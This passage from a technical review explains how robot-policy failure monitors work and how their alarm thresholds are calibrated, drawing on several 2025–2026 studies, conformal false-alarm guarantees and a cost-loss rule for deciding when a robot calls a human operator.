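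An xArm7 robot arm in a toy kitchen lifted a carrot and an eggplant, put corn in a pot and put the pot in a sink. It did 160 runs in familiar arrangements and 469 with objects moved, turned or replaced by unfamiliar ones. The table compares the monitors' calls with the expert's marks. Precision is the share of calls made at marked steps, and recall is the share of marked steps at which a monitor called.

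| Monitor | Precision, familiar | Recall, familiar | Precision, changed | Recall, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on strong labels | 80% | 78% | 73% | 43% |
| Trained on weak labels | 85% | 19% | 71% | 10% |
| Simple entropy threshold | 32% | 82% | 45% | 75% |

The entropy threshold does little better than chance. The reported accuracies imply that about 27% of steps in the familiar arrangements and 43% in the changed ones needed help, so calling at random would have been nearly as precise. The network trained on strong labels uses the uncertainty much more effectively, but in the changed kitchen, where the robot most needs help, it misses more than half the marked steps.

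The step-by-step comparison understates the performance of the monitor trained on weak labels, since an operator needs only one call per failing run. When Karli and colleagues scored whole runs in the familiar arrangements, the two monitors performed about equally well overall. The one trained on strong labels caught 96% of failed runs with a precision of 64%, and the one trained on weak labels caught 73% with a precision of 85%. In a separate test of timing, with runs of about 15 steps, strong labels moved the first call in a failed run from step 7.9 to step 5.6 on average, but raised the number of needless calls per successful run about sixfold, from 0.12 to 0.71. Karli and colleagues didn't test whether help at those moments would have saved the task.

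Raw entropy also predicted failure poorly in OpenVLA, another token-based model. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds on OpenVLA's token entropy in simulation. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The thresholds scored between 0.49 and 0.52, and guessing scores 0.5.

Output uncertainty also misses confident mistakes, and it can be high when nothing is wrong. If there are two equally good ways to grasp a cup, the distribution is spread out even though neither grasp is dangerous. Many newer models don't output tokens whose probabilities could be used to measure uncertainty. They generate a smooth movement from random noise, so measuring their output uncertainty requires generating and comparing many movements at every step, which is too slow for real-time use.

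### Unfamiliar activations and inconsistent plans

The monitor in *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) computes two signals using only the plan the model already generates. It raises an alarm if either signal passes its threshold, and it needs no recordings of failures.

One signal comes from inside the network. Just before the last layer, the network has turned the camera images and instruction into a long list of numbers, its features. The monitor measures how far these are from the features it recorded on the training data, using the squared Mahalanobis distance:

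*d*² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)

Here *f* is the current list of features, *μ* is their average in the training data and Σ is their covariance. With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average, squared. If the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 11 has a distance of 9. With many features, the covariance also accounts for which features usually rise together, so a rare combination has a large distance even if each value is ordinary. The monitor computes a distance for each future movement in the plan and keeps the largest. The model starts from random noise, which would make the features vary even if the scene didn't, so the monitor always computes them from the same noise.

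The other signal compares successive plans. The model plans a series of movements, the robot makes the first few, and the model plans again. The unused end of the old plan and the beginning of the new one cover the same moments, so they should roughly agree. Suppose the old plan put the gripper at 100, 110 and 120 mm along one axis over the next three moments. If the new plan puts it at 102, 111 and 119 mm, the average disagreement is 1.3 mm. Because a given error matters more in a small, careful movement, the monitor divides this by the range of the new plan's motion, 17 mm, which gives 0.08. If the new plan instead runs backwards through 130, 120 and 110 mm, the result is 0.83.

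A single change of plan can be harmless, so the monitor smooths this signal by counting each new reading for only a tenth of the running score. This delays the alarm. If the readings jumped from 0.08 to 0.83 and stayed there, the score would not cross an alarm threshold of 0.5 until the eighth new plan.

The two signals detect different failures. Plan disagreement works well when the robot makes fast, jerky movements in an unfamiliar situation. Feature distance works better when the robot endlessly retries an action or falls back on a stock movement unrelated to the scene, because the plans may then agree perfectly.

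Seligmann and colleagues tested the monitor on six real tasks with two models, π0.5 and X-VLA, and about 80 runs for each policy. Their main metric is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of runs that failed, so scores on different tasks aren't strictly comparable. Averaged over the 12 task-model pairs, plan disagreement alone scores 0.89, feature distance alone 0.82 and the combination 0.86.

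On average, the combination scores slightly worse than the better of its two signals. Because it goes off when either signal is high, it also gives the false alarms of both. In the kitchen task with π0.5, plan disagreement scored 0.99 and feature distance 0.62, and combining them gave 0.74. The argument for combining them is that nobody knows beforehand which failures a robot will have. The combination's worst score was 0.63, against 0.60 and 0.58 for the separate signals, and it has a small advantage on a second metric that rewards early alarms. It adds only 1 ms to π0.5's planning time of 77 ms and 3 ms to X-VLA's 136 ms.

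Both signals can miss a robot that stops confidently before the job is done, or one that ignores its instruction. The robot with the wrong bracket may well have familiar features and steady plans.

### Unusual but harmless

Feature distance measures how unfamiliar a situation is, but an unfamiliar situation can be harmless. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) distinguishes anomalies from failures. An anomaly is any departure from the demonstrations the robot learned from, and a failure is an anomaly that ruins the task. A spilled cup is a failure, while a person walking past in the background is only an anomaly. A robot that calls an operator for both will call far too often in any workplace with people in it.

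Their system, FIDeL, first looks for anomalies and then filters out the harmless ones. It divides each camera image into patches and stores each patch's average appearance and usual variation at every moment of the demonstrations. While the robot works, FIDeL uses a method called optimal transport to match the patches of the current image to the stored ones with the smallest total difference. It repeats this for every moment of the demonstrations and keeps the best match, so working slowly doesn't count as an anomaly by itself. The total difference for the best match is the anomaly score.

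If too many patches exceed their thresholds, the system passes the case to a vision-language model. The model receives a description of the task, the matching image from a demonstration, the current image and a heat map of the suspicious area. It then classifies the anomaly as harmless or a failure.

Rolland and colleagues report the AUROC for the anomaly score alone. This is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50%. The AUROC was 86.7% on a soldering task that a robot performed by itself, and 70.5% on a more varied set of ten household and industrial tasks that a person performed by teleoperation. Because these figures cover only anomalies, they don't measure how well the system recognises failures.

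On the soldering task, the share of non-failure images that FIDeL left unflagged without its filter fell by 23 percentage points when harmless anomalies were counted as normal. FAIL-Detect, an earlier monitor that learns only from successful runs, has no such filter and also flagged too many images. With the filter, FIDeL flagged 85.8% of images that showed a failure and left 74.8% of the others unflagged. This is a large improvement, but about one in four harmless images still triggers an alarm. A task produces many images and a single alarm is enough to call the operator, so the robot could interrupt well over a quarter of successful tasks.

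The vision-language model can only remove alarms, because it never receives an image in which the first stage found nothing unusual. FIDeL is weak on tasks where the order of actions matters, such as pressing buttons in a set sequence, because each individual image of a wrong sequence may look like one from the demonstrations.

### Learning from runs that failed

A monitor can also learn to recognize failure from recordings of failed runs, but people usually know only that a run failed, not when it began to go wrong. An earlier method, SAFE, labelled every moment of a failed run as failing. If a robot grasped a carrot correctly and then dropped it beside the bowl, SAFE labelled the grasp as failing too.

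Park and colleagues train a monitor to find when a failure starts, without anyone labeling that moment. The monitor is a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. It takes the policy's internal features as input and outputs a score at each step. Training requires the highest score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful run by a margin. Within a failed run, it also requires the average score after the sharpest rise to exceed the average before it.

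They tested the monitor on tasks it hadn't trained on. In simulation, its balanced accuracy was 0.83 with OpenVLA and 0.89 with π0 on one benchmark, and 0.71 with π0.5 on another. On a real xArm 6 with π0.5, it was 0.91 for tasks with cubes and 0.97 for kitchen tasks. In the OpenVLA test, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.67 on familiar tasks to 0.51 on new ones. A new task is unfamiliar even when it is going well, so distance from past experience no longer helps predict failure.

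Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, also learned from failed runs, but wanted an alarm that comes with a reason. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the policy's activations as a sum of a few components out of thousands. Software then names components that are active almost only when some fact holds, such as "gripper near the bowl", or just before some action, such as closing the gripper, and keeps only the names that still fit on new runs. The monitor computes a score from which named components are active, for how long, and how often they switch on and off. For example, if the component for closing the gripper is active while the one for being near the bowl is not, the robot is about to close its gripper too early.

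With π0.5 in simulation, this monitor had an AUROC of 0.991 (95% interval 0.980 to 1.000) on 165 held-out runs, 77 of which failed. This AUROC compares whole runs instead of single images. The monitor caught 99% of the failures and gave false alarms in 3% of the successful runs. The median alarm came ten steps after the failure had begun, so even here the monitor was mostly detecting failures quickly rather than predicting them.

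On a physical robot, a Franka Panda arm that put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best variant of the monitor scored 0.84, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00. This score rests on only 11 failures and 8 successes, or 88 pairs of a failed and a successful run, compared with 6,776 pairs in the simulation. A single successful run ranked above all 11 failures could lower the score by 0.125. The 0.84 is also biased upward, because it is the best result from several variants tested on the same 19 runs. The main version scored 0.70, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.95, which includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. On a second task, stacking cups, the main version scored 0.60 and the best variant 0.70.

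The small number of runs explains the wide interval but perhaps not the lower score. When Ahmed and colleagues cut their OpenVLA simulation data down to the same numbers of failures and successes, the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. They attribute the lower score to the length of the recordings. The operator stopped a failing robot about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of the images from a failed run showed the failure. In the OpenVLA simulations, where a failed run continued to its time limit, 64 to 66% of the images showed it. Their test can't rule out other differences between a simulator and a real robot as the cause. But if they are right, the lower score is more relevant to escalation, because an operator has to hear about the problem in those first seconds to prevent damage.

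The best variant caught 8 of the 11 stove failures and raised one false alarm among the 8 successes. The median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. The explanations were less reliable, naming the right failure in 3 of the 8 stove failures that could be scored using the labels.

### Forecasting the next few movements

A scene can look normal even when the robot's planned movements will cause a failure. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) therefore score the planned movements before the robot makes them. They first train a detector on images from successful and failed runs to compress each image into a short list of numbers and compute a risk score from that list. They then train a second network to predict, from the current list and the planned movements, what the list will be after the robot has moved. The detector also scores this predicted list, and an alarm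 goes off if either the present or the predicted score passes its threshold.

ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 0.80 over four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark. It also averaged 0.80 on a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes, ranging from 0.71 for the cloth to 0.90 for the plates. The real-robot test logged alarms without stopping the robot, which made it possible to count false alarms. The forecast added about 14 ms to the policy's 67 ms.

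Most of the accuracy comes from the present image. In the simulations, the detector alone averaged 0.78, and the forecast added about two points. The forecast had more effect on timing, moving the average first alarm in a failed run from 49% of the way through to 40%, with a missed failure counted as 100%. Some of that gain is automatic, since adding a second source of alarms can make the first alarm earlier but not later.

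The forecast depends on the planned movements. When Liu and colleagues gave the predictor movements from a different run of the same task, its balanced accuracy with OpenVLA fell from 0.76 to 0.67. But the forecast covers only the next few movements, and the detector that scores it learned from recordings of particular failures. An accurate forecast of a new kind of failure may still get a low score if that failure looks like nothing in those recordings.

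### A probability before the task starts

The monitors above work during the task, which is too late for some jobs. A robot with its arm around an underwater valve, for example, may have no safe way to stop. Ening, Mohammed and Utne (2025), in *Towards a framework for evaluation of spatial uncertainty for risk-based robotic decision-making*, estimate the probability of failure before the arm moves. They intend the method for remotely operated underwater vehicles that maintain oil and gas equipment, but tested it with a simulated Franka arm on land.

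The inputs are six standard deviations, three for the object's estimated position and three for its orientation. The classifier, Gaussian naive Bayes, fits a bell curve to each of the six inputs among past successes, and another among past failures. For a new object, it multiplies the heights of the six success curves by the overall share of successes to get a number *S*, and does the same with the failures to get *F*. The estimated probability of failure is

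*p* = *F*/(*S* + *F*)

Of 1,000 simulated attempts to pick up a brass pump part, move it 20 cm and turn it, 641 succeeded. The classifier predicted the outcome correctly 67% of the time. Always predicting success would have been right 64% of the time, so the classifier's yes-or-no prediction adds very little. The classifier correctly predicted 127 of 358 failures.

The probabilities are more useful, because Ening and colleagues checked them against what happened. They sorted the predictions by risk into ten groups of about 90. The median predicted risk was 10% in the lowest group, where 11% of attempts failed, and 91% in the highest, where 63% failed. In between, the predicted risks were mostly too low. With an escalation threshold of 25%, the robot would have gone ahead with the attempts in two groups where the predicted risk was around 20% but about 30% failed.

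They also tried six cases with position estimates from a real 3D camera. All six failed in the simulator, though the classifier had predicted success for four. The camera software's estimates agreed closely with each other but were all off in the same way, so the standard deviations were small despite the large errors. Repeated scans of a printer can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Each trained classifier is valid only for one object, one task and one robot set-up.

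Despite its faults, this model outputs a probability of failure, which is needed for the rule *p* > *τ*, and most failure monitors don't. The feature distance in VLA-FAIL has no upper limit, so it isn't a probability. Park and colleagues' monitor outputs numbers between 0 and 1, but its training depends only on the differences between them. Liu and colleagues train their detector towards 0 throughout a successful run and towards a value that rises steadily from 0 to 1 in a failed one, so a score of 0.5 means roughly that the scene looks like the middle of a failed run. Karli and colleagues' help score is closer to a probability, but with strong labels it estimates whether an expert would mark the step, not whether the task will fail.

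A score with a high AUROC isn't necessarily a probability of failure, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, squaring scores that all lie between 0 and 1 doesn't change the AUROC, but it turns a score of 0.3 into 0.09. A robot that calls the operator when the score exceeds 0.1 would call with the original score but not with the squared one. A threshold corresponds to a known risk only once someone has measured how often runs with that score fail.

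## Calibrating an alarm to a known false-alarm rate

A monitor's score doesn't have to be a probability to be useful. A developer who knows how high the score climbs during tasks that go well can set a threshold that such tasks will rarely cross. Conformal prediction is a method for doing this with a stated error rate, and it needs no recordings of failures:

1. Let the robot work while the monitor logs its scores silently, and collect *n* successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
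2. Record the highest score in each run. A run sets off the alarm only if this peak exceeds the threshold, so the other scores don't matter.
3. Choose *a*, the acceptable share of successful runs with a false alarm. The right value depends on what calls and failures cost.
4. Sort the peaks from lowest to highest and set the threshold at number *k* in the list, where the brackets mean rounding up:

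*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉

With 99 runs and *a* = 0.05, *k* is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest peak. If the next successful run is of the same kind as the other 99, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a 5% probability. The argument doesn't assume any particular distribution, such as a bell curve. Squaring all the scores would also square the threshold and leave every alarm unchanged.

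With 19 runs, *k* is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest peak. With 18 runs, *k* is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 peaks. Using the highest of them as the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of up to 1 in 19, or 5.3%, and only an alarm that never goes off could guarantee a lower rate. For a false-alarm rate of *a*, the rule needs at least 1/*a* − 1 successful runs, which is 99 for a rate of 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

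Robot experiments often have few successful runs for calibration. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) set a threshold at the 95% level from ten successful runs of a real robot pushing a chair. Ten runs are too few to guarantee the corresponding 5% false-alarm rate. The lowest rate they can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%. In the test, the monitor caught eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

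The recorded number has to match the alarm rule. Ahmed and colleagues sound the alarm only when the score stays above the threshold for three frames in a row, so that a single noisy frame can't trigger a call. For such an alarm, the number to rank is the highest level that the score stayed at or above for three frames in a row, which is often lower than the peak.

### What the guarantee covers

The 5% is an average over all the sets of calibration runs that the developer might have collected, so the rate for a particular set can be higher. With 19 runs, about one set in seven gives a threshold with a long-run false-alarm rate above 10%. With 99 runs, about one in forty does. *E-valuator* (2025), which is about software agents rather than robots, gives a stricter guarantee that, with a chosen confidence, the threshold from the developer's own set keeps the rate below the limit. To be 95% confident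 of a rate of at most 5%, a developer who uses the highest peak as the threshold needs 59 successful runs instead of 19.

The 5% is also an average over tasks. Suppose four in five jobs are bracket-sorting, with false alarms in 1% of good runs, and the rest are cable-plugging, with false alarms in 21%. The overall rate is 5%, but an operator who handles only the cable jobs gets false alarms at about four times that rate.

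The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, because the rule uses no failed runs. A monitor that outputs random numbers can meet the same 5% limit, and it would catch about 5% of failures.

Finally, the calibration runs and the new run must be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. Successive scores within a run are closely related, but this does no harm when the rule uses one number per run. Changes between runs can break exchangeability. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the surroundings or in operators' behaviour. Retraining the robot's policy also calls for new calibration runs.

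### FAIL-Detect

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, which uses a threshold that varies over the course of the task. A high score may be normal while the gripper closes on an object but a sign of trouble while the arm moves through empty space. A constant threshold has to be high enough to avoid false alarms during the grasp, so it misses trouble when the arm is in empty space.

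The developer splits the successful calibration runs into two groups. The first group gives the average score *μ* at each moment *t* and an allowance *s* for how much the runs vary at that moment. For each run in the second group, the software finds the largest excess over the average, measured in units of *s*. Ranking these excesses gives a single multiplier *h*, and the threshold is

*η*(*t*) = *μ*(*t*) + *h* × *s*(*t*)

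If *h* is 1.5, a grasp with an average score of 10 and an allowance of 4 has a threshold of 16. Free movement with an average of 2 and an allowance of 1 has a threshold of 3.5. A score of 8 sets off the alarm during free movement but not during the grasp. Each run still contributes one number to the ranking, so the false-alarm rate applies to whole runs.

Xu and colleagues tried several scores, all either learned from successful demonstrations or computed without training. The best, logpZO, uses a network that learns to turn familiar robot observations (image features and joint readings) into Gaussian noise. The score is the sum of the squares of the network's outputs. It is higher for unfamiliar observations because the network turns them into numbers that are too large for ordinary noise.

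In simulation, robots put a square nut on a rod, moved a can between bins, assembled a tool-hanging frame, and passed a hammer from one arm to another. In half the tests, the experimenters raised the camera by 10 cm partway through. On a real station with two Franka arms, the robot folded a towel twice and pushed it into a corner, or set a fallen cup upright and wiped up the spill. The changes in the real-station tests were a person tugging at the towel, a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and a cleaning towel of a new colour.

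Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot when the best score was used for each setting. Anyone who must choose a score beforehand should expect lower accuracy. LogpZO had the highest accuracy in more than half of the 16 simulated comparisons and in seven of the 12 real ones. A baseline that measures the distance from an observation to the nearest of 64 clusters of training data had the highest accuracy in none of the simulated comparisons and one of the real ones.

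The other baseline, STAC, draws 256 possible plans at every step and measures how much successive sets disagree. It came first in four of the simulated comparisons, but at 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 for logpZO, it was too slow for the real robot. It also raised its alarms very late. Xu and colleagues gave STAC a time-varying threshold to see how much its constant threshold contributed to the late alarms. The table gives times in simulation steps for runs without the camera change.

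| Task | Average successful run | STAC alarm, constant threshold | STAC alarm, time-varying threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on rod | 151 | 352 | 119 |
| Hammer transfer | 469 | 655 | 313 |
| Tool frame | 480 | 662 | 295 |
| Can | 116 | 384 | 306 |

With the constant threshold, the average alarm came after a successful robot would have finished. The time-varying threshold corrected this delay in three of the four tasks. It also improved accuracy in those three, but reduced it in the fourth, the can task.

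The stated 5% rate had little support on the real robot. Five of the eight calibrations there set *h* from fewer than the 19 runs needed to support that rate, and one used only 12, which can't support a rate below 7.7%. Xu and colleagues noticed that changing *a* between 1% and 10% had little effect on the real robot, because the calibration sets were so small that the ranked value stayed the same.

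### A surgical robot with 19 calibration runs

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, apply the ranked-value rule with 19 successful runs per task, the smallest set that allows a 5% false-alarm rate. For each of four tasks, they set a constant threshold at the highest peak among those runs. Two tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, were simulated. The other two, pulling back synthetic tissue and inserting a shunt, used a real da Vinci research robot.

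Their monitor learns to predict what the camera will show a few frames ahead from recent images and the movements the policy has commanded. It then scores how unlikely the actual image is. This can reveal a slipping needle even if each image looks normal on its own.

With the robot's wrist camera, the monitor caught 306 of 320 failures (95.6%) and raised false alarms in two of 80 successful runs (2.5%). With so few successes, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is about 0.7% to 8.7%. Both false alarms came from the ring task, which made up 20 of the 80 successful runs. When Huang and colleagues retrained the monitor from different random starting points, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.7%.

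The experimenters caused 230 of the failures themselves, for example by opening the gripper or freezing the camera. The monitor caught 98.7% of these and 87.8% of the 90 that arose naturally. Alarms came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, so the operator would learn of a dropped needle only after it fell, though quickly.

The same experiment shows that a monitor can have a low false-alarm rate and still miss most failures. With a fixed camera and the same calibration rule, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 46% of failures. Another score from the same network, based on how uncertain its predictions were, also produced no false alarms with the wrist camera but caught only 4% of failures.

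If a robot calls the operator when either of two cameras raises an alarm, each camera needs a stricter false-alarm limit than it would alone. By Boole's inequality, two alarms that are each limited to a 5% false-alarm rate can have a combined rate of up to 10%. Here the combined rate happened to stay at 2.5%, and the second camera raised the share of failures caught by less than one percentage point.

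Huang and colleagues also tried time-varying thresholds, which raised no false alarms with the wrist camera but caught 87.5% of failures instead of 95.6%. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) chose a constant threshold because a changed scene can change the robot's pace. If a robot reaches for the cup three seconds late, a time-varying threshold compares its grasp with the point in earlier runs when the arm was already carrying the cup. A developer has more reason to vary the threshold for a repetitive, evenly timed task than for one in which the robot often pauses or retries.

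### When the workplace changes

Lee and Har kept their threshold unchanged when they moved from familiar scenes to altered ones. Their score measures how much small random changes to the model's weights alter the planned movements. In 12 simulated task sets with moved objects, new surroundings or objects that looked different, balanced accuracy averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.91. They then calibrated the threshold for a real arm on 20 successful runs with a green cup. When they tested it with a black cup, balanced accuracy was 0.83. The threshold was still useful, but the 5% guarantee applied only to the green cup.

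FAIL-Detect did worse. Its thresholds still worked after the camera change in simulation, but when the real towel was crumpled or had a new colour, most of the scores flagged many successful runs, in some cases nearly all of them. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow and jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Recalibrating in the new setting helped, but it requires a new set of successful runs from a setting where the robot often fails.

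In *RESCUE* (2026), a monitor modelled on SAFE had a false-alarm rate of 26.5% in the test, although its threshold had been chosen for 5% on validation runs. Its score still ranked failures well, so the problem was the threshold rather than the score. Using disagreement among several movements sampled from π0.5 as the signal instead gave a false-alarm rate of 2.3%.

One remedy is to include some of the expected changes in the calibration runs. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions, both to train a SAFE-style monitor and to set its threshold. On a real Franka arm, F1 (a combination of precision and recall), averaged over values of *a* from 0.1 to 0.9, rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with the policy π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 with π0-FAST. But so many runs failed that an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73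 with π0 and 0.77 with π0-FAST, so with π0 the improved monitor still did worse than calling the operator every time. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the extra runs don't restore the formal guarantee.

Ward and colleagues tested the monitor on a two-armed mobile robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. A technician more than 7,000 miles away steered the robot during the recordings. The monitor scores a learned predictor's uncertainty about what the gripper cameras will show next. With thresholds from seven good runs and *a* set to 15%, the monitor flagged 95% of failed runs and gave false alarms in 12% of good ones (standard deviation 17 percentage points), averaged over 32 ways of dividing the good runs between calibration and testing. At the same setting, a score based on how smoothly the robot moved gave false alarms in 35% of good runs, and random scores did so in 45%.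 Ward and colleagues attribute this to the small number of runs.

### Rates per step, per task and per shift

A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret unless it is stated per step or per run. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the steps in good runs, and each run has 300 steps. If the errors were independent, 95% of good runs would contain at least one false alarm, but the share could be as low as 1% if the errors were concentrated in the same few runs. Scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the true share lies between these figures and can only be found by counting the good runs that contain a false alarm.

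*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) compares thresholds set separately for each time step with conformal thresholds for whole runs. The step-by-step thresholds are lower, so they give earlier warnings but more false alarms. The whole-run thresholds keep false alarms down, but Römer and colleagues consider them better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them.

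A threshold calibrated per run can also look miscalibrated when false alarms are counted per step. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) track the positions of objects and score how far they depart from demonstrations. With *a* = 0.05, their thresholds flagged 0.2% to 3% of normal steps, which they describe as a mismatch. But *a* limits the share of runs with an alarm. If 5% of good runs cross the threshold and each stays above it for a fifth of its length, only 1% of steps are flagged. Their level is still approximate, as they acknowledge, because they use the plain 95% quantile of the calibration scores without the correction that replaces *n* with *n* + 1.

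An operator notices how many false alarms occur in a shift. At 5% per task, a robot that completes 100 good tasks in a day raises five false alarms on average, and a day without any is rare. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026), a statistical paper that isn't about robots, likewise limits false alarms over time, by capping the chance of at least one within a moving window such as 30 days.

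### How many alarms are real

Even a correctly calibrated alarm can be wrong most of the time. Suppose that 2% of tasks fail, that the monitor catches 90% of failures, and that 5% of good runs trigger an alarm. In 1,000 tasks, there are 20 failures, of which the monitor catches 18. Among the 980 good runs, it raises 49 false alarms. The operator gets 67 calls, and 18 of them, or about 27%, are real. In general, if a share *f* of tasks fail and the monitor catches a share *r* of failures, the share of real alarms is

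*f* × *r* / (*f* × *r* + (1 − *f*) × *a*)

Catching every failure would raise the share of alarms that are real from 27% to only 29%. Lowering the false-alarm rate *a* has much more effect. For half the alarms to be real, *a* has to fall to about 1.8%, which takes at least 54 successful calibration runs. It also takes a higher threshold, which usually means missing more failures. If a change in the workplace instead raised *a* to the 26.5% in *RESCUE*, only about 6% of the alarms would be real.

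## Choosing the threshold by weighing costs

An alarm that is wrong three times in four can still be worth having if failures are expensive and calls are cheap. The simplest way to choose the escalation threshold is to compare the average cost of going ahead with the average cost of calling. The comparison needs four numbers:

- *p*, the probability of failure if the robot acts alone
- *q*, the probability of failure if the operator helps
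- *L*, the loss from a failure
- *H*, the cost of a call, in the operator's time and the robot's

Going ahead alone costs *pL* on average. Calling costs *H* for certain, plus *qL* for the failures that happen despite the help. Calling is cheaper when *pL* > *H* + *qL*. Dividing by *L* gives the rule: escalate when

*p* > *q* + *H*/*L*

The plan in the printer example had a 2.3% risk of collision because of heading error and sensor noise. If *q* is 1%, a call costs $10 and a collision does $2,000 of damage, the threshold is 1% + 0.5% = 1.5%, so the robot should call. Going ahead would cost $46 on average, and calling would cost $30. If the arm is reaching past something cheaper and *L* is only $500, the threshold is 1% + 2% = 3%, so the robot should go ahead, at an average cost of $11.50 instead of $15. The two options cost the same when *L* is about $770.

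A mobile manipulator that serves several machines therefore needs a separate threshold for each. A single threshold for the whole factory will be too high at the milling machine and too low at the bin of plastic cups.

Meteorologists call this calculation the cost-loss problem. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, apply it to the shepherd's village. The villagers lose *C* in work whenever they run to help, and *L* in sheep if they stay at home and the wolf is real. They should run when the probability of a wolf exceeds *C*/*L*. This threshold has no *q* because running always saves the flock, whereas a remote operator can't guarantee a rescue.

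### Estimating *q* and *H*

The operator may not answer, or may decline to help. Suppose that help comes with probability *h*, that the robot goes ahead alone if it doesn't, and that asking costs *H* either way. The threshold becomes

*τ* = *q* + *H*/(*hL*)

*Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes MICoBot, a robot that estimates a person's willingness to help and updates the estimate as they talk. In one run, the estimate fell to 5% after two refusals in a row. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. For the $2,000 printer, a 5% estimate would put the threshold at 11%, and an 80% estimate would put it at about 1.6%. The robot will pester people if it overestimates their willingness, and rely on skills it is bad at if it underestimates it. A paid operator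 is less likely to refuse than a housemate, but may be busy with another robot.

*H* also depends on what the robot asks for. In *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025), the options include choosing from a list, controlling part of the motion and full teleoperation, and the robot weighs how much each would reduce its uncertainty against the effort it would take. The cost rule can cover this choice too if the robot computes *H* + *qL* for each kind of help and picks the cheapest. Suppose full teleoperation costs $10 and leaves a risk of 1%, while a quick choice between two grasps costs $2 and leaves 1.8%. For the $2,000 printer, teleoperation is better ($30 against $38). With *L* at $500, the quick choice is best at $11, slightly less than the $11.50 for going ahead alone, while teleoperation comes to $15.

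### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that *p* is accurate. Serfling and colleagues' simulated robot among pedestrians, which greatly underestimated its risk, would hardly ever have reached a threshold of 1.5%. Random error matters less than this kind of bias. A robot with two equally credible estimates, 1% and 5%, can use the average of 3%, because the expected cost is linear in *p*. But at the printer, a needless call wastes at most $30, while failing to make a necessary call can cost nearly $2,000.

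*H* should include the cost of waiting for an operator, which varies through the day. If the operator takes five minutes to become free and the stopped robot holds up work worth $2 a minute, *H* doubles to $20 and the threshold rises to 2%.

The probability of injury needs its own limit, because the cost rule doesn't limit *q*. With *L* at $10 million for an injury, the threshold would drop to just above *q*, and the robot would call before almost every move with a risk above 1%. But after the call, it would still go ahead with a 1% chance of hurting somebody. Under a separate limit, the arm doesn't move if the probability of injury is too high, even if the operator approves. Below that limit, the cost rule deals with damage to things.

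The rule also allows only two choices, although a robot can often take another look. Suppose the whole 2.3% comes from the chance that a box is standing in a corner the camera can't see, and that moving the camera costs $1 and shows whether the box is there. The robot then goes ahead safely in the 97.7% of cases where the corner is empty, and calls the operator for $30 in the other 2.3%. The average cost is $1 + 0.023 × $30, or about $1.69, compared with $30 for calling at once.

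### A fixed threshold or a policy over time

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the robot does nothing in the meantime. Suppose another robot's arm is swinging towards the $2,000 printer, and *p* is 10%. Within one second, there is an 80% chance that the arm turns away, which reduces *p* to zero, and a 20% chance that it keeps coming, which raises *p* to 50%. Calling now costs $30. Waiting a second and calling only if the arm keeps coming costs 0.2 × ($10 + *q* × $2,000). If the delay raises *q* from 1% to 2%, waiting costs $10, so the robot should wait even though *p* is far above the 1.5% threshold. If the delay raises *q* above 7%, the robot should call immediately.

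A Markov decision process applies this reasoning to many steps. It lists the states that the scene can be in, the actions available in each, the cost of each action and the probability that it leads to each next state. A computer then works backwards from the end. With *k* steps left, the lowest expected cost from state *s* is

*J*ₖ(*s*) = min over *a* of [*C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *J*ₖ₋₁(*s*′)]

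where *a* is an action, *C* its immediate cost and *s*′ a possible next state. The best action is the one that gives the minimum. Minimising expected cost is the same as maximising expected utility, with the costs as negative utilities.

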